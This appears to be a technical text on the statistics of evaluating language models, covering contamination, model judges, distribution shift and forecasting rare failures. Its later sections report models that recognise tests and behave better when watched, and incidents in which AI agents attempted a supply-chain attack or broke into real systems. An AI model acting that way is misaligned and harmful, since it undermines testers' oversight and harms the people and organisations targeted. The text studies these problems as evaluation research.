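The Ladder controls what a leaderboard reveals, but the questions of many language-model benchmarks are public and can end up in training data, which is known as contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and would get 70% of the others right, it scores 76%. A larger test from the same contaminated source would narrow the interval around 76% but leave the bias unchanged.

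Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of problems from MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark. The model completed more than half of the problems exactly, but it completed none from a set released after the model. Gains on MATH-500 are therefore poor evidence of better reasoning in that model.

The main reply is that reusing a test set may raise scores without changing which model is best. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a long-used image-recognition benchmark. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test, but their ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores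 in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of the substantial overfitting that a participant could produce by combining random submissions.

This is good evidence about reuse but does not settle the question of contamination. The ImageNet models generally learned from the same training images, whereas each developer of a language model collects its own text, so one model's training text may include a test that another's does not. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems while the strongest models showed little change, so a GSM8K ranking that included both groups would have been partly wrong.

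### Model judges

For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main forms, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores may miss small differences and may change when the judge changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic errors, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the position of an answer. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) add in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that judges tend to prefer their own answers and longer ones.

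A judge that is usually right can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and we grade other models against its answers. Model A is right wherever the judge is right and on half of the remaining questions, so its true accuracy is 90%. Model B is always right. A agrees with the judge on the 80% of questions where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same. A therefore scores 90%, while B scores only 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever every model is right wherever the judge is right.

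A judge that agrees with human graders on a fraction r of answers can still have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction, and the bias can differ from model to model. The judge is therefore guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their human-graded scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of machine grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data of many kinds, with no assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For a benchmark score, the judge grades N answers, and both people and the judge grade a separate random sample of n answers. The estimate is

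average judge grade on the N answers + average of (human grade − judge grade) on the n answers.

For example, suppose the judge passes 84% of 10,000 answers. On the 500 answers that people also grade, the judge passes 83% and people pass 79%. The judge's pass rate is 4 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 4 points from 84% gives an estimate of 80%. The expected correction exactly cancels the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is.

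Its variance is

Var(judge grade)/N + Var(human grade − judge grade)/n.

The first term is small when N is large, so precision depends on how often the judge and the people differ. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80%, and the judge is wrong on 10% of answers, half of them too generous and half too strict. The human grades alone have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per answer. The difference between human and judge grades is +1 on 5% of answers, −1 on another 5% and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The ratio is 1.6, so 500 human grades combined with the judge's grades give the same precision as 800 human grades alone.

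If the judge is wrong on 20% of answers, the variance of the difference is 0.20, and the correction makes the estimate less precise than human grades alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ estimated from the data. A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the original method. With the best weight, the estimate is essentially never less precise than human grades alone. In the example with 10% errors, the best weight is about 0.69, and the estimate is as precise as one from 1.9 times as many human labels, compared with 1.6 times for the original method. At 20% errors, the best weight gives a factor of about 1.2.

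Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far any such method can reduce the number of human labels needed. Even with unlimited machine grades, the number falls by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. If the judge's grades are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels.

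The limit comes from the judge's own errors. If a model is wrong on 5% of answers, a judge no better than the model is also wrong on at least 5%. At best, the judge catches every error the model makes but also rejects an equal number of correct answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The factor is then 1.9, and it approaches 2 as the model's error rate falls.

The theorem covers right-or-wrong grades, unbiased estimates and human labels on a random sample. It does not apply to the example with 80% accuracy, because the judge's agreement of 90% is higher than the model's score. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the human work by up to a factor of 4, so larger savings are possible where grading is much easier than answering. In experiments with right-or-wrong grades on the knowledge test MMLU and the chat test MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2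 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B. On MMLU it was often far below 2. Machine grades therefore save the least human work on the new models that people most want to evaluate.

### Scores for a stated distribution of prompts

An ordinary benchmark is a sample from a population that nobody has defined. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (AISTATS 2026) defines the population first, starting with a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks a connected group of facts, builds a question whose answer requires combining them, and adds realistic noise such as synonyms and distracting passages. Anyone can run the program to draw independent prompts, so the independent sampling that the confidence intervals assume holds by construction.

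The "certificate" is a high-confidence bound on the probability that the model correctly answers a prompt from this distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,611 prompts are enough for a margin of 2 points at 95% confidence. The certificate is an average-case guarantee, despite its name. It improves on an ordinary score because the distribution μ is written down, so a user can judge whether it resembles the intended use.

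Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, start from the intended use instead. In their method, HIP-LLM, they describe that use with an operational profile, a software engineering term for a distribution over the tasks users bring. They define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure.

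Suppose a model errs on 1% of writing tasks, 5% of factual questions and 20% of coding tasks. For an office whose work is 60% writing, 30% factual questions and 10% coding, the model's error rate is 4.1%, and the probability that it gets ten tasks in a row right is 66%. For a programmer whose work is 80% coding and 10% each of the others, the error rate is 16.6% and that probability is 16%. A benchmark score that weights the three kinds of task by their number of test questions does not give the error rate for either user.

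The error rates are also uncertain, which matters more over a long run of tasks. Suppose a model has completed 100 test tasks without an error. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next 100 tasks also succeed is 101/201, or about 50%. Prior knowledge equivalent to another 100 successes would raise it to 201/301, or about 67%. HIP-LLM uses a range of prior beliefs and reports the resulting range of estimates. It also uses results on one kind of task to inform estimates for related ones, such as coding in Python and in C++. The method assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a new session, so it does not apply to agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

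### Consistency across repeats and variants

Two models with the same average score can differ in how predictable they are. For example, model A might have a 97% chance of success on every prompt, while model B always succeeds on 97% of prompts and always fails on the other 3%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 97% | 97% | An average-case guarantee for one answer |
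| At least one success in four | over 99.9% | 97% | The accuracy of a system with a perfect verifier and four tries |
| Four successes in four | 89% | 97% | The share of prompts on which a user can rely on the model |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies this idea to tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Google's benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures resemble those of model A. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1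 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

These figures do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy prompts, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the test good at exposing inconsistency but makes failures more common than in everyday use. With 136 families, a consistency score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between the leading models may be due to chance. About 80% of the prompts remain private, which offers some protection against contamination.

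Consistency is the measure closest to a per-input guarantee, but four repeats establish little about any one prompt. A model that succeeds on a prompt 84% of the time passes all four tries about half the time. After four successes, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 47%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is above 99% would take about 300 successes in a row on that prompt.

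## When use differs from the test

The confidence intervals in the previous section apply to the population the test questions came from. Users' prompts come from a different distribution, and a test result carries over to it only under further assumptions. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the classical bound for rules with yes/no answers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and used on another's.

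### The domain-adaptation bound

For any rule h in a class H,

error in use ≤ error in tests + D/2 + λ.

D is a distance between the distribution of inputs in tests and the distribution in use. The best joint rule, h*, is the rule in H with the smallest sum of error in tests and error in use, and λ is that sum. The proof takes three steps.

1. If h is wrong on an input, then either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. The error of h in use is therefore at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
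2. D is defined as twice the largest difference, for any two rules in H, between their rates of disagreement in tests and in use. Moving from use to tests therefore changes the rate by at most D/2.
3. In tests, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two test errors combined.

The developer can estimate D from unlabelled inputs alone, by training a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use. If the best classifier of the required form is right 70% of the time on an equal mixture of the two, D/2 is 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 40 percentage points. For a filter with a test error of 5% and a λ of 2%, the error in use would then be guaranteed to be at most 47%.

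For a language model, only the test error is easy to measure. A classifier that falls short of the best one understates D, which makes the bound too low. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for halfspaces, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The bound also needs a margin for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 100 and a million inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 22 percentage points. For a VC dimension of a billion, the margin falls below 100 points only after about a trillion inputs.

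The last term, λ, depends on the correct answers for cases seen in use, and is large if those answers have changed since the test. A developer with enough labelled cases from use to estimate λ could measure the error directly. The bound is therefore most useful when there is another reason to believe λ is small.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training objective removes the first term, leaving the distance and λ. This can at most halve the bound, because λ is at least as large as the smallest training error in the class. Estimating λ still generally requires labels from use.

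### Failures that tests rarely reach

Suppose engineers test a self-driving car where it seldom snows, and a customer buys it in a region where it snows all winter. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses this example for a lower bound on how badly a tester can misjudge the risk. A safe model and an unsafe one behave identically except on a set of inputs with probability ε in tests and δ in use. On that set, the unsafe model's failure rate is higher by L. The tester draws m independent inputs from the test distribution and sees only the outputs. For at least one of the two models, any estimate of the failure rate in use then has an expected error of at least

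(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For ε = 1/10,000, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and m = 1,000, this is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the safe model never fails, the true failure rate is either 0 or 0.1.

With probability 90.5%, none of the 1,000 inputs belongs to the set, so the tester sees the same results from both models and must give both the same estimate. The average distance of any single estimate from 0 and 0.1 is at least 0.05. This direct argument gives a bound of 0.045, twice Srivastava's figure, because the general lemma in his proof loses a factor of two.

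The test result is still correct for the test distribution. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and the unsafe model's failure rate in tests is only 0.01%. But the dangerous inputs are 1,000 times as common in use. If a developer knew that no kind of input was more than ten times as common in use as in tests, the same 1,000 results would support a bound of 3% on the failure rate in use. Nobody knows such a limit for a general chatbot.

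The tester needs ln(20)/ε inputs, or about 30,000, to see at least one failure with 95% probability. With inputs drawn from use, about 30 would be enough.

If the developer has access to the model's internals, Srivastava considers using a probe, a program that detects from the model's internal activity whether an input belongs to the dangerous set. Running the probe on unlabelled inputs from use gives an estimate of how common the set is in use. The developer must still find out how often the model fails on inputs in the set. Srivastava's formula takes that rate from test inputs, but hardly any of them belong to the set, so in practice the developer would also have to label some inputs from use.

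A tester who can choose inputs may do much better, for instance by looking for snow. When the tester chooses each input after seeing earlier outputs, Srivastava's bound is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.00002 in the example. A separate result uses cryptography to construct a model that fails only on inputs containing a secret code, which no efficient tester could find. Both results describe worst cases, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not show that ordinary trained models have such hidden triggers.

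### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A learner can avoid some of these failures by declining to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved the first guarantee for such learners that holds for any new distribution of inputs. Unlike the conformal repairs described earlier, it needs neither a list of possible shifts nor weights.

Suppose a rule answers "yes" only inside an unknown interval, and the labelled examples are "yes" at 4 and 6 and "no" at 1 and 9. A learner that abstains between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9 makes no errors, wherever the new inputs fall. If all the examples are "no", the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. The learner then counts the unlabelled new inputs in each gap, abstains in every gap that contains more than k of them, and answers "no" everywhere else. The interval fits inside one gap, so the learner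 makes at most k errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to any class with a finite VC dimension.

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on all the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
3. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule is left.

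The true rule agrees with h on the labelled examples. If h were wrong on many of the inputs it still answers, the true rule would qualify in step 2, so the search would not have ended.

With n labelled examples, n new inputs and a VC dimension of d, let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

where δ is again the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of the inputs in use and abstains on at most ε* of the inputs from the original distribution. For upright rectangles (d = 4), a million examples and a δ of 5%, these limits are 4.3% and 2.2%. Without a shift, 351 examples were enough for an error of 5%. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the combined rate of errors and abstentions can shrink no faster than √(d/n) in general.

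The limit on abstentions covers only inputs like the old ones, so on an entirely new population the learner may abstain every time. The guarantee also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. The search in step 2 is computationally intractable for many simple classes. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters, then tested it on both lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of Rejectron that ignores labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals.

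### Certifying accuracy on new data

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the learner reject a new data set as a whole. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs of the kind met in use. It either rejects these inputs or accepts them and returns a rule. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, the rule's error in use is at most ε, with high probability. Completeness means that if the inputs have the same distribution in training and in use, the learner will probably accept.

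Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of input features. If any moment in the new data differs too much from its value in the training data, the learner rejects the new data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching moments ensure that two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the new data. The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials that are close together. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, the learner must compare about 4.6 million averages.

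*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to small neural networks. The table gives examples from both papers, where N is the number of features.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, when one fits all the data | Gaussian | N^O(log 1/ε) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform over ±1 values | about N^O(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
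| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform over ±1 values | N^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, with a condition on moments | Polynomial in N and 1/ε |

Some of these running times are impractical. For the intersection of two halfspaces with ε = 10%, the exponent is about 6,400, ignoring constants. For other classes, including convex sets, the 2023 paper proves that certification takes time exponential in N, although ordinary learning is faster. If no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the guaranteed error also includes a multiple of λ, and no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

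Assumptions about the training data are hard to remove. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that without them, rejecting whole data sets is computationally as hard as abstaining on single inputs. A learner that rejects a data set has detected a difference between the training inputs and the new ones, and the proof combines many such decisions into a rule for abstaining on individual inputs. Abstaining is already thought to be intractable for halfspaces, so deciding whether to reject a whole data set is now thought to be intractable for them too.

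Language models are far outside this theory because they have dozens of layers and their training text is not Gaussian or uniform. The certificates also cover only a rule that the algorithm itself has fitted, so a developer could not use them for an existing model. A developer can still compare unlabelled prompts from the test with those from actual use, and decline to rely on the test result if they differ. But without a theorem that covers the model, passing this check does not guarantee accuracy.

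### Models that recognise tests

A language model can respond to differences between tests and use. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of the inputs it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of test inputs and 1% of real inputs as tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%, while the rate in use is 9.9%. In Srivastava's terms, the dangerous inputs are those the model classifies as real, so ε is small and δ is close to 1.

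If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests is not a sample of its behaviour in use. Running more tests with the same telltale features only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Reweighting the test prompts to match real use doesn't help either if none of them looks real to the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to make its tests more realistic. In November 2025, it described a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. With this tool, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri, the open-source framework it is built on. But the Claude models AISI tested could still distinguish simulated sessions from records of real coding work.

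AISI tested models in 297 scenarios where they acted as research agents inside AI companies, and in April 2026 reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The scenarios were not independent samples of real use. If they had been, the rule of three would have put a model's sabotage rate below about 1%. AISI advised caution, partly because the scenarios cover only a limited range of misbehaviour.

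The clearest recent case began by accident in a July cybersecurity test, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on. AISI later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested.

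These results could mean that the newer models behave better or that they are better at recognising a test. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. This is some evidence against test recognition having a large effect on its behaviour, but the model may not have believed what it was told.

Even the direction of the effect is disputed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four other incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere, so tests could overstate the danger.

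References to testing in a model's output are also an imperfect measure of what the model has detected. Signs of a test may change its behaviour even if the output never mentions them, and a mention does not show that the behaviour changed. An experiment that varied only these signs would show how much they affect one model's behaviour on one task, but the result might not hold for other models or tasks.

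### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures don't appear in tests only because use involves far more prompts than testing does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such failures from tests in which none has occurred. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is far too small to expect the behaviour in a single response. They then extrapolate from the prompts with the highest probabilities to the larger number of prompts in use.

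The method assumes that −ln p for the worst prompt in n falls as a power of n. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, p is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set. Extreme value theory, the study of maxima of large samples, gives some justification for the curve's shape.

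A failure that is unlikely on any single prompt can become likely over many prompts. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

The main experiments used older Claude models and requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

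Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest p would exceed one half.

This method can forecast further than the rule of three allows because it uses more information about each prompt and assumes a particular shape for the tail. It also assumes that test prompts and prompts in use have the same distribution, and the experiments did not cover shifts in that distribution or attackers who adapt to the model. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, the measured values of p will be too low, and so will the forecast.

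### Monitoring as a source of new samples

Evaluating conversations from actual use avoids the problem of an unrepresentative test, provided the model cannot detect the monitoring. Reviewers can apply the rule of three to a random sample of one week's responses, but they must keep sampling as the prompts and the model change. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest p in real traffic, which could warn a developer before the first failure and would make the forecasts less vulnerable to distribution shift.

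Random samples of a few hundred responses will miss very rare failures, so developers also scan large numbers of transcripts automatically. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is limited evidence about how much such a scan misses, because a scan that detected each serious incident independently with a probability of 47% would still find all four about 5% of the time.

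A developer can estimate how many failures a scan misses by having people check some of the transcripts it did not flag. Suppose a scan flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find no failures in a random 3,000 of the rest. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate among the unflagged conversations, which allows for as many as 990 undetected failures.
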